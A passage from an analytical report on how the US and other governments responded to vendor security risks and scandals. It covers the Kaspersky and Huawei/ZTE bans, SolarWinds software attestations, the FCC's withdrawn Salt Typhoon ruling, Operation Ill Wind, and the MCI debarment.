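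The judges mainly considered whether the burden was so far out of proportion to its stated purpose that the purpose must be a pretext. Protecting government computers was plainly a legitimate purpose, and they did not require Congress to wait until the danger had caused provable harm. They considered both the "not insignificant" probability of an intrusion and the damage it could do. The company also remained free to sell to anyone but the government. The court compared the ban to a customer's decision "to take its business elsewhere", in a line Courthouse News quoted. The judges added that a damaged reputation costs a company money but does not hurt it the way it would hurt a person.

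Kaspersky had also proposed milder measures, including a time limit on the ban and a condition that the company leave Russia. The court thought these would either protect the government less or burden the company nearly as much. It also doubted that the fuller debarment procedure would have saved Kaspersky's federal sales.

That reasoning leaves Congress a great deal of room, but it depended partly on private buyers still being able to choose Kaspersky, which remained true for less than six years.

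### From federal buyers to all buyers

The federal licenses made up only about 0.03% of Kaspersky's annual US sales, which implies total US sales of roughly $180 million. Official suspicion mattered much more, and the retailer Best Buy had stopped selling its products less than a week before the directive.

In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, the FCC put Kaspersky's security products on its Covered List. The review that led to a national sales ban had already begun. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), on August 25, 2021, the Justice Department asked the Commerce Department to examine Kaspersky. Commerce demanded documents in May 2022, sent the company its initial findings in October 2023 and received the company's written defense in January 2024. It announced the ban on June 20, 2024, almost three years after the referral and far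 beyond its 180-day target.

Commerce's reasoning closely followed Duke's. Kaspersky's engineers in Russia wrote the code and could change it, and Russian law obliged the company to help the FSB, which Kaspersky did not dispute. By then the company processed North American users' threat data in Switzerland, and it offered further changes to its American staffing and operations. Commerce answered that people in Russia would still be able to reach customers' computers. It added that the company could do harm without planting malware itself, by telling Russian hackers which customers had which weaknesses.

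Kaspersky could not sign new American customers after July 20, 2024, and had to stop updating existing customers' software on September 29. An antivirus program soon loses most of its value without updates, so the second date effectively ended the product in the United States. People who kept using it faced no penalty. CISA says on its web page about the old directive that the 2024 ban has no exceptions, but Commerce exempted purely informational services, such as training and threat intelligence.

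On the day of the announcement, Commerce also put three Kaspersky companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024) gives the reason as cooperation with Russian military and intelligence authorities. The listing accused Kaspersky of having cooperated, whereas the earlier measures concerned what Russia might make it do. The announcement gave no examples of this cooperation.

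Kaspersky began closing its American operations on July 20, 2024 (International Trade Insights, 2024). It continued to operate elsewhere, and in June 2026 it was negotiating with manufacturers in India and Saudi Arabia to build equipment for its software (CNews, *«Касперский» запускает производство на новых континентах*, 2026). Ukraine added Kaspersky's antivirus to its list of prohibited software the same month (Сизов, *Держспецзв’язку розширила перелік забороненого програмного забезпечення та мережевого обладнання*, 2026).

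### Huawei and ZTE

The case against the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE moved much more slowly at first. The House intelligence committee investigated them for almost a year and published its report on October 8, 2012. Its Republican and Democratic leaders recommended keeping both companies' equipment out of government systems and urged private network operators to look for other suppliers. They argued that China could use the equipment for spying or sabotage, and that the companies had not fully explained their ties to the Chinese state and the Communist Party. The committee did not try to test the equipment for flaws, and it kept part of its evidence in a classified annex. Both companies denied that they would spy for China.

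The recommendations were not binding. A March 2013 spending law required four federal agencies, including NASA and the Justice Department, to assess the risk of espionage before buying information systems from companies with links to the Chinese state. The December 2017 act that banned Kaspersky products across the federal government also barred the Pentagon from using Huawei and ZTE equipment in its nuclear and homeland defense missions.

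Section 889 of the next defense authorization act, which became law on August 13, 2018, extended the exclusion to all agencies. They had to stop buying the equipment within a year. After two years, they could no longer sign contracts without a waiver with any company that used the equipment as a substantial or essential part of its own systems, even in work unrelated to the government. The ban on Kaspersky had no such provision. Huawei sued in Texas, and in February 2020 a federal judge dismissed the case, relying heavily on the Kaspersky decision.

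ZTE had meanwhile faced a much harsher measure for proven misconduct. It pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally sending American technology to Iran. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the people responsible and barred American companies from supplying it for seven years. ZTE relied on American chips and halted its main operations within weeks. President Trump then intervened, and Commerce lifted the order in July after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine and replace its leadership. The order could have destroyed the company, but it lasted only about three months because ZTE could meet conditions to have it lifted, an option the section 889 ban does not offer.

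In May 2019 the Commerce Department placed Huawei on the Entity List, so suppliers needed a license to sell it American technology. Commerce cited an indictment accusing the company of evading sanctions on Iran. Temporary licenses let Huawei keep supporting existing networks until August 2020. In May 2020 Commerce extended the rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American tools. The restrictions did severe damage to Huawei, whose revenue fell by 29% in 2021. It had recovered most of the loss by 2024, largely through sales in China.

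### Britain's reversal

Britain had tried to manage the risk by inspection. From 2010 Huawei paid for a testing center in Banbury, where security-cleared staff examined its equipment, overseen by British intelligence. In 2019 the center's oversight board reported serious defects in Huawei's software engineering and could offer only limited assurance about the risk to British networks. Staff also had trouble confirming that the code they inspected matched the code running in the equipment. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority, did not believe the defects came from interference by the Chinese state.

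On January 28, 2020, the British government decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of the phone networks and limit it to 35% of the rest. On May 15, an American rule restricted Huawei's supply of chips. The British security authority concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, and that the authority could no longer be confident of judging their security. On July 14, ministers told operators to buy no new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers expected the restrictions to delay the 5G network by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

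Inspectors had found nothing new in Huawei's equipment in those six months. The United States had cut off Huawei's supply of parts, which changed the product, and had also pressed Britain to exclude the company altogether. The technical reason is credible, but the decision also solved a political problem, because members of the governing party had rebelled over the issue in March. The decision had no legal force until Parliament passed the necessary act in November 2021 and the government sent binding notices to 35 operators in October 2022. Operators had begun to comply long before that because they did not want to install equipment they would soon have to remove.

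German operators agreed in 2024 to remove critical Huawei and ZTE components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would require mobile operators in every member state to phase out suppliers it classes as high-risk.

### Paying for replacement

American agencies had little Huawei equipment, so the burden fell on small, mostly rural phone companies, which had bought it because it was cheap. In June 2020 the FCC stopped them from spending federal subsidies on it. Congress had already created a program to reimburse carriers for removing and replacing the equipment, and gave the program $1.9 billion that December.

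That sum reflected the carriers' early estimate of about $1.8 billion. When they submitted detailed applications, they asked for $5.6 billion, and in 2022 the FCC accepted costs of $4.98 billion. The shortfall was $3.08 billion, so each carrier could recover only about 40 percent of its accepted costs. Some warned that they would have to leave the program or shut down parts of their networks. Much of the equipment that the government had ordered removed as an urgent danger kept running because the program lacked money.

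Congress covered the $3.08 billion shortfall in removal funding in December 2024 by letting the FCC borrow the money. The FCC is to repay the loan from an auction of radio frequencies, which it scheduled for June 2026, more than five years after the first appropriation. Replacing a network costs more than the price of the new equipment, because a carrier must often send crews to every tower and keep the old network running while it builds the new one.

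| Vendor | Step | Who had to act or stop | Time since the first public step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | Senate hearing, March 2017 | Nobody | – |
| | Removal from purchasing lists, July 2017 | Agencies buying through them | 103 days |
| | Directive, September 2017 | Civilian agencies | 167 days |
| | Statute, December 2017 | The whole federal government | 257 days |
| | Commerce ban, June 2024 | Kaspersky, for all US customers | 7 years |
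| Huawei and ZTE | House report, October 2012 | Nobody | – |
| | Spending law, March 2013 | Four federal bodies | 5 months |
| | Section 889, August 2018 | All agencies, then contractors | 6 years |
| | Subsidy ban, June 2020 | Subsidized carriers | 8 years |
| | FCC equipment rules, November 2022 | Sellers of new models | 10 years |

Reaction time is hard to measure in either case because there was no single incident at the vendor to count from. The times in the table start from the first step that clearly put each company on the public agenda. By that measure, Congress took under nine months to ban Kaspersky from the government and almost six years to ban Huawei and ZTE. The cost of removal probably explains part of the difference, though Kaspersky also attracted attention just after a Russian attack on an American election. Each ban also made the next one easier, because officials could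 cite the earlier decision as evidence of risk and fewer people were still using the product.

### The argument from foreign control

In both cases the government argued that a state hostile to the buyer could compel the vendor to help it, that the product gave the vendor access to important systems, and that the buyer might never detect the misuse. The argument relies on Russia's FSB laws in the Kaspersky case and, in the other, on China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organizations to support state intelligence work. If the argument is right, a clean record proves little, because a state would have good reason to leave a useful vendor alone until a crisis.

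The companies replied that nobody had published proof of misuse, and both Huawei and Kaspersky offered their source code for inspection. The reply is accurate as far as the public evidence goes, and it would be a strong defense against a charge of misconduct, but it does not answer a claim about future misuse. Inspection helps less than it seems to, because a vendor can change its software with the next update, and the British center's difficulties show that even the current version is hard to check.

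The weakness of the argument against Kaspersky is that it applies to many other companies. Every Russian software company is subject to the same laws, and many foreign ones do business in Russia. Kaspersky asked why Congress had not banned them all. The D.C. Circuit answered that Kaspersky's ties differed in degree and kind, and that experts had warned about Kaspersky and not the others. The first reason concerns risk, but the second largely reflects how much attention Kaspersky had drawn, since experts testify about the companies that committees ask them about. Other governments can also use the argument against American vendors, since US law can compel them to hand over data.

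A ban based on a vendor's home country also leaves the vendor almost no remedy. The company would have to move its ownership, engineers and servers out of that country, and the Commerce Department considered anything less inadequate in Kaspersky's case. A company that has committed fraud can dismiss the people responsible and regain its eligibility, which is roughly how ZTE got its supply ban lifted.

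The government has continued to use this argument. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove products made by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company (SecurityWeek, *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems*, 2026). The same month it banned Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup and security software, from federal systems (Federal News Network, *DHS bans Swiss cyber firm from federal systems*, 2026). US intelligence agencies had excluded Acronis a year earlier, so a ban again spread from one part of the government to others. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US order to purge Acronis tied to years of scrutiny*, traced the order to concerns about Russian ties that had lasted through several administrations.

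## Rules imposed on all vendors after one scandal or breach

The bans on Kaspersky and Huawei imposed no requirements on their competitors. After other incidents, the government has let the vendor involved keep selling and has written rules for its whole industry. SolarWinds, the software company whose product Russian hackers used to get into nine federal agencies in 2020, stayed eligible for federal contracts. The government then required software companies, including those that had not been hacked, to sign statements about how they wrote their code.

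A sector-wide rule makes sense when an incident reveals a weakness that most vendors probably share, because excluding one company would only move the work to another with the same fault. It also suits officials who cannot do without the vendor at fault. However, it burdens careful companies because of a careless one's failure. Trade associations can also fight such a rule for years, whereas Kaspersky fought its ban more or less alone.

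### Operation Ill Wind

In 1986 a defense contractor in Virginia reported that a consultant had offered to sell inside information about a competitor's bid. The FBI and Navy investigators tapped telephones and kept the case secret until June 14, 1988, when agents searched dozens of homes and offices around the country. Consultants, some of them former officials, had been bribing Pentagon staff for details of competing bids, which they sold to contractors. Prosecutors brought cases against more than 60 contractors, consultants and officials, including Melvyn Paisley, a former assistant secretary of the Navy. The computer company Unisys agreed in 1991 to pay up to $190 million.

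The investigation fitted Birkland's definition of a focusing event unusually well, since Congress, the contractors and the public all learned of it on the same day. The new rules became law 156 days later, on November 17, 1988, as part of the *Office of Federal Procurement Policy Act Amendments of 1988*. Burman, who was acting head of the White House's procurement policy office in the late 1980s, later testified that Congress passed them to prevent the abuses that Ill Wind had disclosed. Congress put the rules in a bill that amended and extended the law establishing that office, which probably let them pass some months sooner.

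The rules, known as the Procurement Integrity Act, applied to both companies and officials. During a competition, a company could not offer the officials involved a job or a gift, or seek confidential information about the other bids, and the officials could not ask for or accept jobs or gifts. Officials who had worked on a contract also faced limits on working for the winner. On contracts above $100,000, the manager responsible for the bid had to certify in writing that he or she knew of no violation, or describe any that had occurred. The manager also had to certify that everyone who had worked substantially on the bid had promised to report violations.

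The rules took effect in July 1989. Congress suspended them that December for a year, after officials and contractors complained. They stayed in force from then until February 1996, when Congress rewrote them in that year's defense authorization act. *Reworking the Procurement Integrity Act*, a legal commentary on a 1995 bill with similar aims, called the certification requirements "onerous" and supported dropping them, along with job restrictions that duplicated other laws. The 1996 act ended the contractors' certifications but kept the bans on leaking and obtaining bid information. It replaced the older job restrictions with a one-year ban on officials taking pay from a contractor if they had held certain roles on its contracts above $10 million. These bans are still law.

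It is hard to say whether the act reduced corruption, because no one has a reliable count from before and after 1988. Covert deals come to light only when someone is caught. Bribery was already a crime, and the Ill Wind prosecutors did not need the new law. Corruption certainly continued after the act. In 2004 Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force buyer, pleaded guilty to negotiating a job with Boeing while she was handling its business. A certification would have been a weak safeguard against her or Paisley, because people willing to take a bribe will usually sign a false form. The best argument for the certification is that it made honest managers question their staff and made it harder for a company to claim ignorance later.

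### SolarWinds

On December 13, 2020, the security company FireEye announced that hackers had hidden a backdoor in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds program that large organizations use to manage their networks. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. SolarWinds had sent the compromised software to about 18,000 customers, according to GAO (2021), though the hackers broke into only a small fraction of them.

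CISA issued an emergency directive the same day, giving civilian agencies until noon on December 14 to disconnect Orion or switch it off. The directive applied only to the agencies and imposed no new duties on SolarWinds or its competitors. Agencies could later reconnect a repaired version.

The underlying weakness was already known. GAO was already reviewing how 23 agencies managed supply chain risk, and two days after FireEye's announcement it reported that none had fully adopted the recommended practices. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's technical standards, had published a framework for secure software development in April, eight months before the disclosure.

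President Biden used that framework in Executive Order 14028, which he signed on May 12, 2021, 150 days after FireEye's announcement. HSToday's *GAO Reviews Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* says SolarWinds prompted the order "in part". Hackers had also attacked Microsoft's Exchange email software that spring, and ransomware had shut down a major fuel pipeline five days before the signing. The order required NIST to update its guidance and required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to make agencies buy only software that followed it.

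The duty took much longer to reach vendors. OMB issued its instructions, memorandum M-22-18, on September 14, 2022, giving agencies until June 2023 to collect signed statements, called attestations, from the makers of critical software. Two days before that deadline, OMB postponed it until CISA finished a standard form, which it did in March 2024. Agencies therefore had to start collecting attestations for critical software in June 2024, three and a half years after the breach.

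A senior executive attested on the form that the company built its software in separate, protected systems, kept track of the components it used, and checked for security flaws before release. A company that could not attest to a practice had to explain what it did instead and give the agency a plan for fixing the gap. Knowingly signing a false form could lead to prosecution.

GAO found that by March 2024 agencies had fully completed 49 of the 55 leadership and oversight tasks in the executive order. One unfinished task directly affected the attestations. A GAO official told Federal News Network that CISA had not yet issued the list of software types considered critical, although critical software had the earliest deadline.

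These counts measure tasks completed, and nobody has published evidence that the attestations prevented a breach or even changed the way many companies worked. The form did address the right problem. The SolarWinds hackers had entered the system that turns source code into a finished product, and the form's first item covered the security of such systems. But a company that did not know about an intruder could have signed the form in good faith, as SolarWinds might have done in the summer of 2020.

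Biden tried to close that gap with Executive Order 14144 on January 16, 2025, four days before leaving office. The order would have required vendors to send CISA technical evidence supporting their attestations, and the requirement would have gone into the FAR. The Trump administration kept the order on its first day, when it revoked many others. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Cyber Order Changes Biden EO 14144* (2025), a law firm's analysis, suggests that the two administrations agreed on much of it.

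Presidents Biden and Trump disagreed about attestations. On June 6, 2025, 141 days after Biden's order, Trump signed Executive Order 14306, which deleted the earlier order's sections on new vendor requirements. Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), directed NIST to keep improving its framework and to work with industry on showing companies how to apply it. The older attestations remained compulsory for seven more months. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), many in the industry had already taken the June order as a sign that the administration disliked them.

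In a memo on January 23, 2026, OMB's director, Russell Vought, withdrew the 2022 instructions. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and set security policies that fit their own risks. They may use the old form or write a contract term that entitles them to a list of a product's components. Neither Trump's order nor the memo revoked the 2021 executive order.

In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called the attestations "unproven and burdensome" and said they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also argued that they kept agencies from working out their own assurance needs and ignored the danger from insecure hardware. "Unproven" is fair, but the hardware argument is weaker, since OMB could have added a hardware rule without dropping the software one.

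How much of a burden the attestation was is in dispute. Lipner, writing in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* on behalf of SAFECode, a group that promotes secure software development, said it was not especially burdensome for a company with a mature security program. The group's main complaint had been that the form covered only some of NIST's practices. The attestation may have been more of a burden for small vendors without such a program, but they were also the most likely to have something to fix. The withdrawal could even add paperwork, because vendors had one common form to sign and each agency may now ask for something different.

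SolarWinds itself fared fairly well. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued it in 2023 for misleading investors about its security, lost most of the case, and dropped the rest in November 2025. CISA closed the emergency directive in January 2026, the same month OMB withdrew the attestation requirement.

### Salt Typhoon

On September 26, 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into American internet providers. Over the next three months, the public learned that the hackers had entered at least nine telecommunications companies, including AT&T and Verizon, and had targeted the phones of Donald Trump and other politicians. They had also got into systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps.

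Nobody could issue an emergency directive to the carriers, because CISA's power covers only federal agencies. The FCC, which regulates the carriers, acted after 111 days. Jessica Rosenworcel, then its chair, circulated a draft in early December. Telecompetitor's *FCC Chair Addresses Cybersecurity, Says CALEA Requires Network Vigilance* (2024) records that it took effect as soon as the commission published it, in mid-January 2025.

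The FCC relied on the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994. Section 105 requires a carrier to ensure that wiretaps within its "switching premises" happen only with legal authority. In *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), the FCC read this as a duty to secure the whole network against unlawful interception. It wrote that a carrier was unlikely to meet that duty without basic measures such as changing default passwords, requiring more than a password to log in, and limiting each employee's access. It added that failing to patch known flaws would also appear to break the law. The FCC also proposed requiring broadcasters, satellite companies and many other providers to adopt security plans and certify every year that they were following them.

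Three trade associations, CTIA, NCTA and USTelecom, asked the commission on February 18, 2025 to withdraw the ruling. By then Brendan Carr, who had voted against it, was chairman. On November 20, 309 days after adopting the ruling, the commission voted 2 to 1 to cancel it and the proposal. The commission had never published the proposal in the Federal Register, so the public comment period had not begun.

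The FCC's withdrawal order makes a reasonable legal case. The 1994 law mentions switching premises, not whole networks. Courts generally understand "interception" to mean capturing a message as it travels, and much of what the hackers could steal was stored data. The FCC may enforce its own rules under the 1994 law, but the ruling was only an interpretation, which the commission adopted five days before a change of administration without asking for comments. Commissioner Anna Gomez, who dissented, thought the law did put a security duty on carriers. She argued that if the problem was procedure and vagueness, the commission could write a clearer rule and take comments on it, but the majority declined her proposal to do so.

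The commission argued on practical grounds that the ruling put the same vague duty on every carrier, whatever its size or risk, and would burden companies that already had good security. Carr added that intelligence officials had warned that regulation would discourage carriers from cooperating with the government. This objection is serious because the FBI and CISA had learned a good deal about the hackers from companies that shared what they found.

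The claim that the ruling was ineffective is harder to accept. The withdrawal order itself says that the hackers got in through publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, which are the kind of problems the January ruling had told carriers to fix. It also says that some of the flaws are still being exploited.

The commission relied instead on voluntary steps. In a letter of October 16, 2025, the trade associations said carriers had sped up patching, reviewed who could log in from outside, searched harder for intruders and set up new ways to share warnings, though they said carriers had taken some of these steps "where practical". The carriers may well have improved their security a great deal, but the ruling was in force for most of that time, so any improvement could have come from the ruling, fear of stricter rules or the shock of the hack.

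Outsiders have had trouble checking whether the networks are secure. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the security firm Mandiant for its assessments of them, but Mandiant refused on instructions from AT&T and Verizon, according to Nextgov's *Senator says AT&T and Verizon blocked release of Salt Typhoon security reports* (2026). In December 2025 Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, believed that the hackers were still inside the networks, but told reporters that intelligence agencies gave "conflicting" assessments (Washington Examiner, *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack 'still inside' government*, 2025). The body best placed to settle the matter was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which Biden's 2021 order had created to investigate major incidents. It was studying Salt Typhoon when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members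 in January 2025.

In June 2022 a report written for CISA found that foreign spies could exploit serious weaknesses in American phone networks, particularly in SS7, an old system that carriers use to route calls between networks. CISA withheld the report until the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, obtained it through a lawsuit and published it in November 2026. Kevin Briggs, a former CISA official who helped commission the report, said that superiors had worried about the agency's relationship with the industry. CISA told the court that the report made technical claims without the information needed to check them.

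Senator Ron Wyden has argued that publishing the report in 2022 would have given Congress time to set compulsory standards and prevent the hack, but this is doubtful. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, cites two former officials who said the hackers used SS7 only for some early reconnaissance and got into the networks by other means. General security standards might still have helped, but the report was mainly about a different weakness.

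### How fast the rules came and how long they lasted

These cases support only part of the common expectation in technology policy that emergency steps come quickly, lasting rules come slowly, and many of those rules weaken once attention moves on.

| | Ill Wind | SolarWinds | Salt Typhoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | June 14, 1988 | December 13, 2020 | September 26, 2024 |
| Emergency directive | None | Same day | None |
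| First act meant to last | 156 days (statute) | 150 days (executive order) | 111 days (FCC ruling) |
| Vendors' duties begin | 13 months | 3½ years | 111 days |
| Main weakening | February 1996, after 7½ years | January 2026, after 5 years | November 2025, after 14 months |

Only SolarWinds prompted a quick emergency step, and that was a government instruction to its own agencies. To command private companies, officials needed a new law, a new order or a new reading of an old law, which took between three and a half and five and a half months in all three cases. The cases differed more afterwards. Software companies had three more years before they had to sign anything, because NIST, OMB and CISA each had to finish a document before the next step could start.

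The FCC's speed seems to have led to the withdrawal of its ruling. The commission avoided the long wait by interpreting an existing law without public comment, and the lack of a comment period became one of the main grounds for the withdrawal.

The rules did weaken, but fading attention is only one possible explanation. Starks (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*, reports that some officials worry public apathy about Salt Typhoon has reduced support for security rules. But few people were thinking about SolarWinds by 2023, and the Biden administration kept extending its requirements that year and the next. Those requirements were removed when the presidency changed hands. Legal form also mattered. A president can undo an executive order with a signature, and Trump did so in under five months, while the Ill Wind rules were in a statute and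 lasted more than seven years before Congress cut them back.

Politicians of both parties have disliked the certifications that these rules require from vendors. In 1996 a Republican Congress and a Democratic president dropped the contractors' certifications and kept the bans. The Trump administration dropped the software attestations and kept NIST's framework as guidance, and the annual certification that the FCC proposed never reached public comment. A certification is easy to attack because every vendor has to prepare it and every agency has to file it, while any breach or bribe it prevents is never seen. Removing it saves a measurable amount of money, but also removes the document that would show, after the next incident, what the vendor had promised.

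The FCC withdrew the January 2025 ruling but still imposes some binding rules. SC Media's *FCC approves new cybersecurity rules for emergency alerts and undersea cables* (2026) reports that on June 25, 2026, the agency adopted new requirements for companies that take part in the national emergency alert systems. These companies must use strong passwords, install patches promptly and run firewalls. The measures are much the same as in the January 2025 ruling, but they apply to a much smaller set of systems.

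In September 2026, Warner and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced a bill that would set up a working group of carriers, suppliers and officials to write voluntary best practices for phone networks, with optional certification by independent assessors. The group would have 18 months from the bill's passage, so even if Congress passed it before the end of 2026, carriers might not have the practices until mid-2028, nearly four years after the public learned of the hack.

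## Vendors that governments cannot easily replace

The US government did not exclude any of the phone companies that Salt Typhoon broke into. Agencies need a working telephone network, and only a few companies can supply one across the country. The government also depends on a few makers of warplanes and office software. When one of these vendors has a serious incident, officials may have good grounds to exclude it but decide that they can't do without it.

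### What keeps a vendor in place

The main obstacle is usually the switching cost, which is the expense and disruption of replacing a vendor. An agency that changes its email supplier has to move years of messages, retrain staff, rebuild links to other programs and authorize the new system before use. The switching cost is the same however badly the old vendor behaved, so an agency may tolerate a great deal before it switches.

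If only two companies can do the work and the government excludes one, the other can raise its prices, and agencies have no alternative if it fails too. The rival may also be no safer. Salt Typhoon got into several of the largest American carriers, so an agency that left one might have moved to another that the same group had breached.

Even a formally excluded vendor can keep working for the government, because agency heads can waive the exclusion, as the Air Force did for Boeing after suspending three of its units in 2003. Waivers are easiest to justify where an agency depends on the vendor most, so the vendor tends to keep its most important work. Officials who expect to waive an exclusion may not start the procedure at all.

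### What fraud costs a defense contractor

If dependence protects large vendors, an accusation should cost them less than it costs small ones. Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk (1999), in *Defense Procurement Fraud, Penalties, and Contractor Influence*, tested this using share prices. They collected 249 cases of alleged procurement fraud at 98 companies between 1983 and 1995, along with 396 press reports of allegations, indictments, suspensions and fines. They used an event study, which compares how a company's shares moved when a report came out with how the earlier trend predicted they would move. Any extra fall estimates how much investors expect the company to lose in fines, legal costs and future business.

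*Fraud in the DoD* (McLaughlin and Rowe, 2019), by two Air Force investigators, summarizes the results of a study by Karpoff and his co-authors. The paper reports that share prices fell significantly at companies outside the 100 largest defense contractors, but not at the top 100. Karpoff and his co-authors considered three explanations of how penalties work. If penalties were a slap on the wrist, neither group should lose much, and if they were a real deterrent, both should. The difference between the groups favored the third explanation, the "influential contractor" hypothesis, which holds that the government goes easy on companies it needs and makes examples of others.

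Company size alone could produce part of the gap, because a $10 million fine is a much bigger share of a small company's value. Share prices also reflect what investors expected agencies to do, which may differ from what the agencies did. But some actual penalties from the period fit the explanation well. In 1985 General Dynamics received $892.2 million in new contracts on the day the government lifted its suspension. In 1989 the government barred Boeing's Washington office, which sold it nothing, over the office's handling of Pentagon planning documents.

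*Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) examines 296 lawsuits that whistleblowers filed between 2000 and 2012 under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. The study followed each accused company's contracts with the agency concerned over the four years around the filing. It used companies that were not facing an accusation at the time to estimate how those contracts would have changed without the lawsuit.

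During the investigation, agencies did not cut the total value of their contracts with accused companies. They replaced about 14% of their cost-plus contracts, which pay a company's reported costs plus a profit, with fixed-price contracts, under which a company gains nothing by inflating its costs. If the company settled, agencies cut the total by about 15% after the investigation ended.

These agencies seem to have waited for evidence and then acted on it, which is more than we would expect under the influential contractor hypothesis. However, the lawsuits stay sealed while the Justice Department investigates, so agencies could often respond to an allegation before the press knew of it. The companies were also large enough to be publicly traded. The results are therefore weak evidence about small suppliers or about what agencies do under public pressure.

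Agencies can evidently move work elsewhere when they want to. *Choose Your Battles Wisely* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2024) found that companies that successfully protested an agency's handling of a contract later received fewer and smaller contracts and had more of their existing contracts canceled. If officials resent protests, challenging an agency may hurt a vendor more than being accused of cheating one. But companies may also be more likely to protest when they are already losing business.

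McLaughlin and Rowe also asked whether fines prevent further fraud. From 1995 to 2018 they counted 511 cases at 96 defense contractors, which paid about $13.5 billion in penalties. The ten largest contractors paid $7.4 billion, equal to 4.8% of what the Pentagon awarded them in fiscal 2018. In a statistical analysis of 2012 to 2017, the size of a company's fines had almost no relation to whether it committed fraud later. That analysis is shaky because the text counts 213 cases of fraud among 1,021 yearly observations, while the reported average implies about 800 cases. The comparison of penalties with awards is easier to trust, and it suggests that a large contractor can treat fines as a cost of doing business.

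### MCI

WorldCom, which took the name of its subsidiary MCI in 2003, was the federal government's largest telecoms supplier when it announced on June 25, 2002, that it had overstated its earnings by nearly $4 billion. The next month it filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in US history. The false accounting eventually came to about $11 billion.

GSA took 401 days to act against WorldCom. According to GAO's *GSA Actions Leading to Proposed Debarment of WorldCom* (2004), GSA's lawyers began following the case almost immediately, but relied mostly on newspapers, press conferences and websites because grand jury secrecy kept prosecutors from sharing most of what they had. In November 2002 the lawyers recommended suspending two former executives, but thought they had too little evidence against the company. GSA also gave a one-year extension to FTS2001, WorldCom's biggest federal contract,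 which supplied long-distance service across the government. Route Fifty's *GSA extends WorldCom contract but bars tainted former execs* (2002) reports that GSA found the company was still meeting the contract's terms.

GSA's inspector general started a separate review in May 2003 and recommended suspending MCI on June 2. On July 31 GSA proposed to debar the company, which immediately made it ineligible for new contracts. GSA's debarring official based the decision on ten serious weaknesses that auditors had found in MCI's financial controls and on an ethics program that had barely begun. None of the fraud concerned government contracts, so the official used the FAR's general provision for other serious causes.

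Raymond McKenna, GSA's general counsel, said the agency could not have acted sooner because the law required evidence that MCI's problems were continuing, and that evidence arrived only in June 2003. This is a fair reading of the test of present responsibility, but GSA's lawyers had recommended suspending the energy company Enron in March 2002, only months after its collapse. The White House budget director had written to GSA asking it to consider suspending Enron. When Representative John Sweeney drafted an amendment to ban MCI, a White House official told him it might be too controversial, according to the Washington Post article *Federal Ban Doesn't Hurt WorldCom Much* (Witte 2003). Two Virginia congressmen opposed the ban because MCI had its headquarters near their voters.

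In the meantime, MCI won a ten-year State Department contract worth $360 million, a Pentagon contract to build a wireless network in Iraq, and, a few weeks before the ban, a $17 million extension from the House of Representatives. Jerry Edgerton, who ran the company's government business, told Witte that these customers had helped MCI survive. Government work brought in more than $1 billion a year, only 6% of revenue, but he thought an early ban could have led large private clients to cancel too.

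Agencies continued to give MCI new work during the ban. In less than three months, they waived the ban for at least seven contracts worth more than $100 million in total. Six of the waivers extended existing contracts or added orders to them. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's communications, issued five of the waivers and wrote that failing to renew one contract would cause "great harm to the national security of the United States". The Social Security Administration said that without MCI about 250,000 calls a day would have gone unanswered. The Armed Forces Retirement Home worried that its residents might find it harder to stay in touch with their families.

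GSA ended the debarment proceedings on January 7, 2004, 160 days after opening them. In his *Notice of Termination of Proposed Debarment of WorldCom, Inc* (2004), GSA's debarring official, Neurauter, wrote that everyone involved in the fraud appeared to have left and that the company had a new chief executive, board and finance department. A monitor appointed by a federal court, with unlimited access to the company's records, had reported that the company had fixed its accounting weaknesses. MCI agreed to three years of GSA oversight. Two days later GSA extended the company's FTS2001 contract. Washington Technology's *GSA extends WorldCom work* (2004) lists the Defense Department, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Social Security Administration among the customers.

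Before lifting its proposed ban on MCI contracts, GSA asked agencies whether losing MCI would hurt them, and a few large ones said it would. GSA estimated that moving them to another company would cost $100 million to $200 million, according to Government Executive's *Government lifts proposed ban on MCI contracts* (2004). That was roughly a quarter to a half of the nearly $397 million MCI earned from FTS2001 in fiscal 2003. David Drabkin, GSA's head of acquisition policy, said the cost did not affect the decision. Senator Susan Collins objected that federal investigations of the company were still open.

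MCI had a good case for clearance under the FAR, and the government also needed the company, so it is unclear which mattered more. As with Fujitsu, the delay helped MCI, which had over a year to replace its leadership before GSA judged it.

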